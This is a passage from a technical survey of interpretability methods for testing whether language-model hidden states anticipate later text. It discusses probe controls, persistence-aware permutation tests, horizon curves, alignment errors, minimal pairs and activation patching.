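Scrambling every token also breaks grammar, so P(d) combines the effect of word order within sentences with the effect of sentence order. The model may also use the words less well simply because scrambled text is unlike its training data, which would make P(d) too large. The random sequences don't test for this effect, because they are equally unusual whether or not they are scrambled. Moving whole sentences disrupts the text less, although it may still separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

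A version that takes more compute is to train new language models on shuffled text. One model learns from texts whose tokens are shuffled within each text, and another from tokens shuffled across the whole collection. The first can still learn which words occur in the same text, while the second can learn little except how common each token is. If a probe does almost as well on the first model as on one trained on intact text, most of its score comes from vocabulary. However, the models may also differ in how well they learned their task.

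### Control tasks test memorisation, not persistence

A probe can also succeed by memorising an answer for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The test is easily confused with shuffled adjacency. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. In their part-of-speech experiment, "dog" might always be labelled a preposition and "run" an article. They then trained a new probe, with the same design as the original, to predict the random labels.

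Random labels have no connection to grammar, so the probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

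The neural network was barely more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may have scored well on the first layer because it makes words easier to identify.

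Control tasks do not remove persistence, and a forecasting probe that only copies the current topic can have high selectivity. Suppose that in the three-topic texts each sentence receives a random topic determined by its final word, and a probe must predict the random topic of the next sentence. If final words seldom repeat from one sentence to the next and are hard to guess, this probe will score close to 33%. The original probe scores 80%, so its selectivity is about 47 points, all of it due to copying.

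A later variant shuffles whole sequences of labels. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) studied small models that track a changing quantity, such as the nesting depth of brackets. Its control pairs each sequence of hidden states with the complete label sequence of another input, then trains a new probe on the mismatched data. The labels keep their persistence and positions but no longer come from the same input as the hidden states.

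Jiang compared the control probes with a baseline that predicts labels using only their frequency at each position. For bracket depth, the baseline was right 24.23% of the time, the control probes averaged between 24.15% and 24.32%, and the true probes reached 100%. Results were similar on two other tasks, tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones and tracking a series of permutations. Position and the persistence of the labels therefore don't explain the true probes' success.

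Those probes decode the current state, but the control is less informative for forecasts. In the three-topic texts, a probe trained on the topic sequences of other documents would score 33%, while the copying probe scores 80%. The mismatched labels still persist, but the current topic in the hidden state doesn't help predict them. As with any pairing across documents, the gap between the two scores includes everything that copying contributes.

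Shuffling involves many choices, including the unit, the layer and whether to retrain, so researchers risk reporting whichever combination gives the largest gap. For six tests of how far the findings extend, Jiang reduced this risk by writing down the pass/fail rule before training any model for them.

### P-values when neighbouring states are alike

Researchers often shuffle the labels repeatedly to decide whether a score could be due to chance. To get a p-value from N shuffles, they count the shuffles that score at least as well as the true order, add one and divide by N + 1. The p-value cannot be lower than 0.09 with ten shuffles, but it can reach 0.001 with 999.

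The calculation assumes that every order of the labels would be equally likely if the labels and hidden states were unrelated. *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* (2011), a work on analysing neuron firing, describes the hypothesis being tested as there being nothing special about the order of the data. A persistent series violates this hypothesis even if it is unrelated to the hidden states, because topics come in runs and a free permutation breaks them up.

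Two unrelated texts illustrate the problem. Both are long and follow the three-topic rules, and the researcher marks each sentence 1 if its topic is A and 0 otherwise. The true correlation between the two series of marks is zero, but in a sample it will vary around zero. Long runs that happen to overlap make it vary more. For long series, the variance is larger than free permutation assumes by a factor of

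1 + 2 × (c(1)² + c(2)² + c(3)² + …) = 2.8,

where c(k) is the autocorrelation of the marks at a distance of k sentences (0.70, 0.48, 0.33 and so on). A test that should give a false positive 5% of the time therefore gives one about 24% of the time. If the autocorrelation fell by only 5% with each sentence, the rate would be about 66%. Longer texts do not lower these rates, because the permuted correlations shrink along with the true one.

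Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, analysed an extreme case, the random walk. Each value is the previous value plus a new random step, so every step affects all later values. They used distance correlation, which can detect relationships of any form and is zero for independent quantities. Between pairs of independent random walks with 5,000 steps, the distance correlation averaged 0.50, and 82% of the pairs scored above 0.30. Between the individual steps, which are independent of one another, it averaged 0.025.

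Zhu and Xie also proved that a test using unrestricted permutation will find any two independent random walks related if the series are long enough. As the series grow, the permuted scores shrink relative to the true score, so the p-value tends to zero. They make no claim about methods that preserve the order within a series.

Although hidden states are not random walks, Cagnetta and Acevedo found that part of the similarity between them lasts for the whole text. Adding more tokens from the same text does not average that part out, so ten thousand tokens from five documents may provide little more evidence about a document-wide property than five observations would.

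The statistician Udny Yule called such results "nonsense correlations" in 1926. Neuroscientists face them too, because brain activity and behaviour both drift slowly during a recording. Kenneth Harris used Yule's phrase in the title of his 2020 preprint, *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*. The usual remedy is to shuffle in a way that keeps each series intact. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) points out that every way of permuting assumes something about what unrelated data would look like, though researchers often describe permutation tests as free of assumptions.

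Block permutation cuts the series into blocks and shuffles them, keeping the order within each block. *The Gaussian-Linear Hidden Markov model* (2023), which describes software for analysing brain recordings, includes a version that exchanges whole recording sessions and keeps the trials within each session in order. Blocks should be much longer than the persistence. In the three-topic texts, the autocorrelation falls to 0.01 at ten sentences, so blocks of fifty would be almost independent. For real text, the safest block is the whole document, as in Jiang's control. If documents differ in length, the researcher has to exchange labels between documents of similar length or cut the longer one short.

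A circular shift moves every label in a document forward by the same number of places and wraps those at the end around to the beginning. In a five-sentence document, a shift of two places pairs the first hidden state with the fourth label and the third hidden state with the first label. *Dynamic Balance of Excitation and Inhibition in Human and Monkey Neocortex* (2014) compared two related ways of randomising neurons' firing times. One permuted the intervals between firings, while the other shifted all the firings by a single random amount, which kept their order.

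Averaged over all four possible shifts of a five-sentence document, copying matches 67% of the topics, the same as with random pairing. But shifting keeps runs of topics together, except at the break where the end joins the beginning, so the scores vary from shift to shift about as much as they would for unrelated persistent series. Free permutation underestimates this variation.

Circular shifts have their own weaknesses. They join the end of a document to its start, which can put a conclusion next to an introduction. Short documents allow few shifts, so a single five-sentence document cannot give a p-value below 0.20. Most importantly, the method assumes that the series behaves the same way throughout. If papers always end with conclusions, a shift places conclusion labels where they would never occur, and the true order may score higher simply because it matches the layout.

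Shifting without wrapping avoids the join but loses some data at both ends. Suppose the labels behave the same way throughout, and the researcher compares the true alignment with every shift of up to N places in either direction. If hidden states and labels are unrelated, the probability that the true alignment is among the m best is at most m/(N + 1). To rank that high overall, it must also be among the m best in every run of N + 1 consecutive shifts that includes it. When there are no ties, its chance of doing so in a single run, averaged over those runs, is m/(N + 1), and its chance of doing so in all of them can't be higher. With 99 shifts each way, the true alignment therefore has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top five. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) covers tests of this kind.

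Exchanging or shifting whole label series tests only whether hidden states and labels are related at all, so a probe that copies the current topic will pass easily, even if the p-value is correct. A test for anticipation has to compare the probe with the current-label baseline. The researcher can calculate the difference in log loss between the two for each held-out document, then test whether the average difference favours the probe, counting each document as one observation. Persistence within a document then cannot inflate the sample size, and the baseline already accounts for copying.

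## Shifting the position read or the distance predicted

A position shift changes how the probe, the label and the context line up but, unlike a shuffle, leaves the text in order. The term covers four operations that test different things.

| Operation | If the probe copies the present | If the hidden state anticipates later text |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the horizon, training a new probe for each distance | Accuracy falls smoothly towards chance | The probe beats the current-label baseline, perhaps only at certain distances |
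| Test a trained probe at a different horizon | It is as accurate as a probe trained for that horizon | It is less accurate, if the state holds separate information about each later label |
| Read from a different token at the same horizon | Accuracy is the same wherever the current label is equally readable | Accuracy is higher at tokens where the model needs the later information |
| Move the text to another place in the context | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy stays the same |

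Moving the text cannot distinguish copying from anticipation, but it exposes probes that rely on position.

### Copying has a horizon too

Researchers often plot a probe's accuracy against the horizon and look for the distance at which it reaches chance. It is tempting to read that distance as how far ahead the model plans. But copying produces the same kind of curve. Extending the earlier calculation of same-topic rates in the three-topic texts to longer distances gives:

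| Sentences ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying is right | 80.0% | 65.5% | 55.2% | 47.9% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 35.6% |

A probe that reads only the current topic would follow this curve even if the researcher trained it separately for each distance, because repeating the topic is the best forecast up to eight sentences ahead. The apparent planning horizon also depends on the sample size. With 1,000 test pairs from separate texts, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so repeating the topic would clearly beat chance up to seven sentences ahead, or up to nine with 10,000 pairs.

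A more informative curve plots the probe's lead over a current-label baseline refitted at each distance. Even this curve can exaggerate how far ahead the information in the hidden state extends. In the earlier example, one kind of hidden state is followed by the same topic 90% of the time and the other 70%. If these states reveal nothing about later sentences except through the next one, the hidden state adds 0.047 bits to the information from the current topic at one sentence, 0.017 bits at two and 0.008 at three. The lead at three sentences comes entirely from information about the next sentence, which helps predict later ones because topics persist.

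Each distance also needs its own label-frequency baseline. *Internal Planning in Language Models* illustrates this with a label that never varies, which a probe predicts perfectly even though the hidden state contains no information about it. Similarly, accuracy could rise with distance if many of the labels twenty sentences ahead fall in a standard closing paragraph and therefore vary little.

### Two measures of the same model's horizon

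The same study trained language models on sentences from an artificial grammar and probed one with 24 layers and over 0.3 billion parameters. The probes were small neural networks, one for each distance, that read the hidden states from every layer and every position so far. Only the probe for the immediate next token was clearly more accurate than random sampling.

This is weak evidence that the hidden states lack information about later tokens. With up to 24 positions, 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per state, a probe's input could contain about 590,000 numbers. A probe that large can easily miss a useful signal, and the researchers call the results inconclusive. Another set of probes predicted later hidden states with almost the same error at every distance, which could also happen if the probes had learned little more than the average state.

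The study's main measure, described in the first section, is the mutual information between a summary of the text so far and a summary of a later state. In a smaller model trained on the same grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens, and it also fell quickly in the larger model. The horizon is longer by this measure than by the probes, but some of the information that remains at longer distances may reflect persistence, such as properties of the sentence that last for several tokens.

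In a path-finding task, the prompt listed the connections between numbered nodes in random order, and the model wrote a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. When the path had two nodes in between, the hidden states held more information about the second than about the first. A copier's accuracy would not rise with distance like this. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, but also note that the prompt leaves less uncertainty about the second node. By design, the goal had only two neighbours, both on correct paths, while the start had at least four, two of which led to dead ends. A text-only predictor could therefore narrow down the second node more easily by looking up the goal's connections.

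### Models trained to look further ahead

Language models are normally trained to predict only the next token. Multi-token prediction also trains them to predict tokens further ahead, which should put more information about those tokens into their hidden states. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in models with about 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters by training linear probes on the final layer to predict the token at each distance from 1 to 20.

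Multi-token training generally made later tokens easier to predict, but often made the next token somewhat harder to predict. One method, which gives each future token its own linear output layer, had the highest accuracy at distances 2 to 5. Its lead then shrank, and from distance 12 onwards it did worse than ordinary next-token training. The models had trained on tokens up to four positions ahead, so the distances where this method did best roughly match the training distances. Information about nearby tokens may have displaced broader information that would have helped at longer distances, though the accuracy curves alone do not show this.

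The researchers probed every model at the same text positions, so the text's persistence was the same for all of them. Differences between the curves must therefore come from the models or from how well the probes learned. But a model could score higher just by keeping its current token or subject easier to read in the final layer. A current-token baseline at each distance would help separate this effect from anticipation. The researchers also split positions at random, so leakage between neighbouring positions may have raised the scores at every distance.

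LightMTP, the researchers' own method, trains a model to predict its middle-layer hidden state a few positions later. Persistence could make this task trivial, because the model could learn to make all its hidden states alike and then copy the present one. The researchers recognised this and tried adding a penalty on the length of each text's average hidden state, a quantity similar to the average that produced the constant tail in Cagnetta and Acevedo's autocorrelations.

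The penalty raised the probes' accuracy on later tokens but made next-token prediction worse. If the probes had succeeded mainly because hidden states were more similar, the penalty should have lowered their accuracy. But this evidence is indirect, because the penalty applied to an earlier layer than the one the probes read.

### Testing a probe at another horizon

*Internal Planning*, *LightMTP* and *Where's the Plan?* all trained a separate probe for each distance, so their curves cannot show whether probes at different distances use the same information. A researcher can check this by training a probe at one distance and testing it at another without retraining.

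In the three-topic texts, a probe trained to predict the topic one sentence ahead is right 42.8% of the time when its predictions are scored against the topic five sentences ahead. A probe trained to predict five sentences ahead has the same accuracy, because both probes just predict the current topic. If the hidden state held separate information about the fifth sentence, the second probe could do better.

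Accuracy is the better measure here because a probe's confidence is calibrated only for the horizon it was trained on. At the new horizon, the transferred probe still gives the current topic a probability of 0.80, although it is right less than half the time. Its log loss is 2.06 bits, compared with 1.54 for the retrained probe and 1.58 for a baseline that uses only label frequencies. A researcher who looked only at log loss might conclude that the two probes rely on different information.

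Successful transfer does not prove copying, because a hidden state that encoded a plan to spend the next five sentences on topic B would also support the same forecast at every distance. The transition table alone can make transfer fail, so failure is not proof of anticipation. In the three-topic texts, a forward move is slightly more likely than any other outcome at nine sentences. A probe trained at that distance on enough data would learn to predict forward moves, and would be right only 15% of the time when tested at one sentence.

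### Predicting backwards

A probe can also predict an earlier label, such as the topic of the previous sentence. Copying the current sentence's label is right equally often in both directions, because both use the same pairs of neighbouring sentences. However, a rule that guesses the most likely change of topic must be reversed. B is three times as likely as C to follow a sentence on topic A, but C is three times as likely as B to precede one.

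The table compares predictors in both directions. All of them are right for 80% of all pairs. For the changed pairs, the current topic is removed from the possible answers.

| Predictor | Log loss, next topic | Log loss, previous topic | Changed pairs right, next topic | Changed pairs right, previous topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, 0.10 for each other topic | 0.922 | 0.922 | 50% | 50% |
| Forward transition rule | 0.884 | 1.043 | 75% | 25% |
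| Reversed transition rule | 1.043 | 0.884 | 25% | 75% |

The difference appears only if the researcher applies the forward probe to earlier labels without retraining it. A retrained probe learns the reversed rule and reaches 0.884 bits again. If the mix of labels is the same throughout a text, the lowest possible log loss from the current label is equal in both directions, because mutual information is symmetric.

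Hidden states do not have this symmetry, since the model has read the earlier sentences but not the later ones. If the hidden state still records the previous topic, a backward probe can be right every time. A higher score for earlier labels is therefore normal and not evidence against anticipation.

A better score for later labels is more interesting. Suppose the two kinds of hidden state from the example are unrelated to the previous topic. The best log loss is then 0.884 bits backwards and 0.837 bits forwards, a gap equal to the information the hidden state adds about the next topic. But the text alone can produce the same gap, because writers often mention a new topic in passing before they turn to it, and such a mention gives more information about the next sentence than about the previous one. A text-only baseline that uses these mentions would also score better forwards, so the researcher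 should run that baseline in both directions too.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the three preceding tokens, the current token and the next one. On ordinary text in Llama-2-7b, accuracy for the next token rose through the layers, while accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell. If a probe on a late layer predicts later tokens better than earlier ones, the difference may therefore reflect ordinary next-token prediction rather than preparation for text further ahead.

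The loss was much sharper at the last token of a multi-token word or name. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, both "Star" and "Wars" would become hard to recover within the early layers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name. To check whether the probes had seen too few names in training, they looked at the first and middle tokens of names, which did not show as sharp a drop.

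These results also show that persistence depends on the label. In the same deep layer, the current token may be hard to recover while the topic of the text remains easy to read. A topic probe could then succeed in that layer by copying the current label, even though a token probe could not.

### Reading from a different token

Changing the token that the probe reads usually also changes its distance from the label, so researchers must keep that distance fixed to isolate the effect of the reading position. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, did this with the choice between "a" and "an". The correct article depends on the first sound of the next word, as in "a university" but "an hour". A model that writes from left to right must choose the article before it writes that word.

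Kim and Lee used three models with roughly one to three billion parameters and read the hidden state just before the article, so the target word was two tokens ahead. Adapting *Future Lens*, they trained a linear map for each layer from this hidden state to the final-layer state at the article. They converted the predicted state into tokens with the model's output layer and checked whether the correct word was among the top five.

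The control used the same kind of context but replaced the article with a randomly selected token. Both conditions included only cases where the model's top prediction was correct for the target token and for the token after it. In late layers, predictions were much more accurate around articles than around random tokens, with top-five accuracy peaking at about 90%.

Copying the current token cannot explain this result, because the word after an article seldom repeats the word before it. Language, genre and subject do not readily explain the difference either, since the random tokens came from similar contexts. But the control does not match the two sets of positions on how predictable the following word was. Many articles belong to set phrases such as "as a result", where "as" makes both later tokens easier to predict. A text-only baseline applied to both sets would show how much of the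 difference comes from such phrases.

Kim and Lee also tested whether the model uses the forecast. They had found a direction in the word embeddings that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. They mapped this direction back to the hidden state before the article and changed the state along it. In late layers, this reversed the model's choice of article in up to about 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the model.

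The intervention shows that the direction affects the choice of article, but it is less clear that this effect depends on a forecast of the word after the article. In late layers, the hidden state already contains the model's preference for "a" or "an", which indicates that word's first sound. The linear map could have learned to use this preference, in which case changing the state along the mapped direction would alter the article choice directly.

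### Moving the text and predicting from position

A probe may succeed because labels come in a fixed order. Suppose every text has three sentences on topic A, then three on B, then three on C. A probe that uses only a sentence's position can predict every next topic correctly. Copying the current topic is right for six of the eight pairs of neighbouring sentences, or 75%.

The researcher then puts three unrelated sentences before each text and runs the language model again, without retraining the probe. The counting probe treats the first real sentence as the fourth and predicts B next, although the text is still on A. If it continues to predict C beyond the ninth position, it is right for only three of the eight original pairs (37.5%), while copying is still right for 75%.

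In a real model, an added introduction may also change the hidden states because later tokens can attend to it. Accuracy could therefore drop because the hidden states are unfamiliar, because the position has changed, or both. To help separate these causes, the researcher can compare several unrelated introductions of different lengths. If the probe relies on position, its errors should vary with the length of the introduction, whatever its content. This comparison could still miss a probe that follows the document's structure through cues such as headings, which move with the text.

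Mehrafarin and Konstas controlled for position by changing the labels instead of the text. Their probes predict whether an inserted hidden state will lead to a correct answer. The table gives the probes' selectivity, here a difference in AUROC, against each of the two position controls described in the first section.

| Model | Original probe | Selectivity, one random label per position | Selectivity, labels shuffled within a position |
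|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

These are averages over 25 tasks. Selectivity is lower with one random label per position because a probe can do well on that control just by identifying positions, even if position hardly helps with the real task. For LLaMA on a task about true-or-false expressions, the probe for the random position labels had an AUROC of about 0.61, but the probe trained on labels shuffled within each position had 0.51. The hidden states contained some information about position, but it helped very little with the real task. The within-position shuffle is therefore the better measure of how much position inflates the original score.

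Results varied somewhat between tasks. Qwen's probe for a causal judgement task had an AUROC of only 0.524, and its selectivity was −0.021 against the random position labels and 0.042 against the shuffled ones. But selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for every task in both models.

Position also explained little of the probes' success on new tasks. When the researchers tested each probe on the other 24 tasks, the average AUROC was 0.663 for LLaMA and 0.630 for Qwen. Probes trained on labels shuffled within a position averaged 0.518 and 0.507 on the same test, close to chance.

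However, these controls do not remove persistence. The within-position shuffle swaps labels between questions, so it breaks the link between a label and the question's difficulty. A probe that recognised easy questions and gave every state in their reasoning a high score would still have positive selectivity. Calculating AUROC separately within each reasoning chain would remove this advantage, since all states in a chain belong to the same question. Position would then need its own baseline, because success is more common early in the chain.

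### Errors in alignment

An unintended shift of one position can change what a probe measures. In *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, Politis and Pappas (2026) describe such a case in a review of experiments from one research programme. The programme's researchers split a language model between a user's device and a remote server, then trained probes to test how easily someone could recover the user's text from the hidden states passed between the two.

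In one experiment, the code was supposed to pair each hidden state with its own token, but it paired the states for tokens 1 to T − 1 with the labels for tokens 2 to T. The scores therefore measured next-token prediction, although they were reported as evidence about recovering the current token.

Politis and Pappas classify the original claim as invalid, but note that the numbers can still be read as next-token scores. The mistake matters because a low score on the next token is weak evidence of how easily a probe could recover the current one. The experiment therefore lacked the measurement needed to support its claim that the hidden states protected the user's text.

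Pairing a hidden state with the topic of the wrong sentence can raise or lower a probe's accuracy. In the three-topic texts, a probe that reads the current topic should be right about the topic one sentence ahead 80% of the time. Its accuracy rises to 100% if the code pairs the hidden state with the topic of its own sentence, and falls to 65.5% if the code skips a sentence. Either change is much larger than many of the effects a researcher might want to detect.

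Such errors can arise when a program adds a special token at the start of a text but the labels begin with the first word. They can also arise at sentence boundaries, where a hidden state read one token too late includes the first word of the next sentence, and that word may reveal the sentence's topic.

Studies count distance differently. The mutual-information curves in *Internal Planning in Language Models* use distance 0 for the state that determines the next token, while Czinczoll and colleagues use distance 1 for the next token itself. Kim and Lee predict a final-layer state one position later, but the word decoded from it is two tokens ahead. Curves from different studies are comparable only after their distances are converted to the number of tokens between the state read and the label predicted.

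A few checks catch most alignment errors. The researcher can print some texts and mark the token the probe reads and the label it should predict. If the hidden state fully reveals the current label, a probe for a persistent label should usually do best at a distance of zero. For next-token prediction, if a probe on the language model's hidden states is far more accurate than the model itself on the same text, the label has probably leaked into the probe's input.

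## Constructed tasks and interventions that test for anticipation

A probe can beat every copying baseline without detecting a forecast made by the model. The hidden state may contain only facts about the text so far, from which the probe computes its own prediction. Even if the hidden state does contain a forecast, the model may not use it when writing the later text. To address the first problem, researchers construct tasks in which a probe cannot succeed just by recovering facts about the text so far. To test whether the model uses a forecast, they change the hidden state and observe what the model writes.

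### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two texts that differ as little as possible, often by one word, but continue differently. Suppose the three-topic texts now open with a note that names the topic of the fourth sentence, B in one text and C in the other. The three sentences after the note are the same in both texts, and the third is on topic A. The probe predicts the topic of the fourth sentence from the hidden state at the end of the third.

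Copying predicts A for both texts and is always wrong. The transition table predicts B for both, so it is right for exactly one. No predictor that uses only the three shared sentences can average more than 50%, because its input is the same for both texts. With an anti-copy split, a probe can still gain an advantage by predicting likely successors. This design removes that advantage, along with any due to position or language.

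A probe that is right for both texts must therefore respond to the note. But if the model carries forward a trace of the letter in the note, the probe may just be detecting that trace. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) found such traces for every word and number tested. The study made ten copies of each maths word problem, identical except for the last digit of one number. A probe then read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

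In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers up to four times, this probe identified the digit 92% to 97% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It first subtracted the average hidden state of the ten copies, which removes everything they share. It could also identify a number or a colour word in an added sentence that was irrelevant to the problem. A standard probe, which takes one prompt at a time, identified the digit only 15% to 23% of the time. Across four models, standard probes never exceeded 52%, even with about 45,000 training questions.

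A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. Because a probe may read the inputs and do the calculation itself, its success is also weak evidence that the model has computed anything. The minimal-pair probe needs several versions of each question, so it can show that information is present but can't be used to predict the outcome for a single new text.

### Copies, mixtures and computed values

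To rule out a copied answer, the note must determine the later topic without naming it. For example, it could contain two words, each either "red" or "blue", with all four combinations equally common. The fourth sentence is about B if the words match and about C if they differ.

A linear probe given a perfect record of both words cannot learn this rule. It can get at most three of the four combinations right, and the usual training leads it to assign B and C equal probabilities, which gives a log loss of 1 bit. If the hidden state contains the outcome, a linear probe's log loss can approach 0.

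Merin defines the copy ceiling as the accuracy of a probe that receives only copies of the inputs. For two digits a and b, the researcher encodes each as a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the digit, and a linear probe on these lists predicts a result such as the remainder when a + b is divided by 5. If the hidden state contains only separate codes for the two digits, added together as f(a) + g(b), a linear probe on that state cannot beat the ceiling. A higher score shows that the model has combined the digits.

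A layer that mixes a and b in some arbitrary nonlinear way makes many functions of them readable, and a + b may be one of these by accident, even if the model isn't computing the result the problem needs. Merin therefore compared problems that require a + b with otherwise matching problems that require a − b. If the model computes what each problem needs, the sum should stand out in the addition problems and the difference in the subtraction problems.

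An early version of this test, which compared probe accuracies, failed on a case where the answer was known. It did not detect the result of a sum or difference one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote it. Probes could read almost every function of the two digits at that point, including random functions with 99% to 100% accuracy, so their accuracy on the needed result could not be much higher.

The replacement test first removes the variance that copies of the inputs can explain, then measures how much of the remaining variance each possible result explains. The table gives these shares for Ouro-1.4B on word problems that also subtract a third number, c.

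| Problem | Explained by a + b | Explained by a − b |
|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| a − b − c | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The needed result leads by 0.2 percentage points in one type of problem and 0.7 in the other, an average of 0.45. The needed results explain 0.70% on average, so the ratio of the lead to their share is about 0.64 (0.63 from the unrounded figures). The required minimum was 0.30, which Merin had set at about 1.5 times the highest ratio in 420 synthetic data sets. Those data sets contained copies and random mixtures of the inputs but no computed result.

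The finding is narrow because the shares are tiny and a + b also equals the final answer plus c. A hidden state that holds the answer and a copy of c could produce the same pattern, and no probe can distinguish the two cases. In small transformers trained from scratch, the test was also positive at positions where nothing used the value, so a positive result shows that the value is present but not that the model uses it.

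### Paired worlds for a choice not taken

A constructed task can introduce its own shortcuts. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a language model represents the option it is about to reject. The model never describes that option, so the label is not later text, but the same controls apply.

Sion gave Gemma-4-31B-it written rules for small maps. Two actions, A and B, each led through a series of named states to a reward, and the model had to choose the better action. Sion tested whether a probe could identify the second state on the rejected route just before the model answered. The maps came in pairs with the same best action but different rejected routes.

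An earlier version of the task used the last state of the rejected route as the target. In all 300 pilot worlds, that state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a decoder could have found it without following any route. Sion dropped this target before recording any hidden states.

In the main test, whose pass criterion was fixed in advance, the probe identified the right state in both worlds for 2.0% of 293 pairs. Guessing independently in each world among the six candidates would be right for 2.8% of pairs. A baseline that used seven simple features of the text and the model's choice was right for 19.5%.

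These figures are weak evidence that the model does not represent the rejected route, because in follow-up tests on the development data, this kind of probe could not reliably identify even the state next to the chosen action, which the prompt states. The probe compared the hidden state with a fixed vector for each name, and these vectors held no information about where the name appeared on the map.

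Sion then replaced the fixed vectors with the model's hidden states at the places where it had read each name. The probe now found the right state in 68.8% of pairs, but this does not show that the model represented the rejected route. Only two states were possible at the second step, one on each route, so a decoder could identify the state on the chosen route and pick the other. A control that did this was right for 81.8% of pairs. An anti-copy split with two labels fails for the same reason.

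In the next design, the rejected route forked, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two worlds in each pair differed in which branch led to the reward, but the model's choice, the candidate names and the chosen route stayed the same. In one version, the rules that differed came after the names that the probe had to choose between, so the candidates' hidden states were identical in both worlds, as Sion verified. A decoder that used only those states and the model's choice therefore gave the same answer in both worlds and was right exactly half the time.

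The original plan also set the wrong chance level. It counted a pair as a success if the decoder was right in both worlds, and assumed that guessing would succeed 25% of the time, which is true only if the two guesses are independent. A decoder that always gives opposite answers in the two worlds, but chooses at random which world gets which answer, is right in both worlds half the time and wrong in both the other half. In a simulation, every such decoder counted as successful under the 25% rule. Sion switched to accuracy in single worlds, where guessing gives 50% whether or not the guesses are independent.

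With these corrections, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.0% to 55.7%. It passed two sensitivity checks, identifying a state on the chosen route among 12 candidates in 88.6% of worlds and getting that route's continuation right 75.6% of the time. The null result is therefore more informative than the original probe's failure, though a probe that can read the chosen route may not be able to read the rejected one.

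When the rules that differed came before the candidate names, accuracy rose to 70.3%. The candidates' hidden states could then differ between the two worlds, so this score does not isolate what the state before the answer contributes. Sion treats all the results from the forked maps as exploratory. Sion did not run a new test because one with about 600 groups of related worlds would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true lead of two percentage points. The study also included no interventions.

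### Preparing for later tokens or reusing current features

Another control is to choose a target that the probe cannot compute on its own. Wu and colleagues used such a target to distinguish pre-caching (preparing for later tokens) from breadcrumbs (features for the current token that happen to help later).

Pre-caching can arise because later positions read earlier hidden states, so in ordinary training an error at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. The researchers compared this with "myopic" training, which blocks that adjustment. Each position in a myopic model can still read earlier hidden states, but it learns only from the error in its own prediction. Any information in its hidden state that helps later positions must therefore be breadcrumbs.

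One artificial task gives the model a random number x and a switch at each position. The correct output is x when the switch is off and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions when it is on. Computing sin(10x) at the current position never helps with that position's output, but it saves work later. A linear probe cannot derive sin(10x) from x, because the correlation between them is below 10⁻²⁰. If the probe can recover sin(10x) from the hidden state, the model must have computed it.

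In two-layer models with ordinary training, linear probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer. They found the sines of earlier numbers only after the second layer, where the model adds them up. The models learned this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which meant about 90% of the sines were never needed.

Myopic models did much worse. With the switch on 30% of the time, their loss was 1.03, compared with 0.003 for the ordinary model and 1.26 for always answering zero. This shows that transformers can learn to prepare for later positions at a distance when the task strongly rewards doing so.

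Ordinary language gave them much less reason. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens.

| Model | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions. It was better than the ordinary model at the start of a sequence, where there are few earlier positions to use, and fell behind as their number grew.

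A small gap shows that a model can do almost as well without preparing for later tokens, but the ordinary model might still prepare. To check, the researchers trained another model that read the ordinary model's hidden states for earlier tokens and optimised only its own current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so any preparation for later tokens reduces the ordinary model's current accuracy very little. Breadcrumbs therefore explain most of what earlier states contribute in GPT-2.

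The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. But those models started from ordinary pretrained weights, so part of their gap may come from having to adapt to a different kind of training. All of these models are small by current standards, so the growth with size is more relevant today than the gap in GPT-2.

Later positions can use breadcrumbs as well as prepared features, so showing that the model uses a hidden state later does not show that it prepared that state for later use.

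### Changing the hidden state

In activation patching, the researcher runs a model on two texts and replaces a hidden state from the first run with the corresponding state from the second. If the model then continues the first text as it would have continued the second, it uses something in the replacement state.

Persistence can also make an intervention look like evidence of anticipation. Suppose a model writes the three-topic texts and takes the current topic from the hidden state at the end of each sentence. Replacing a state from a sentence on topic A with one from a sentence on topic B raises the chance that the next sentence is on B from 15% to 80%, but only because the model continues the topic of the inserted state.

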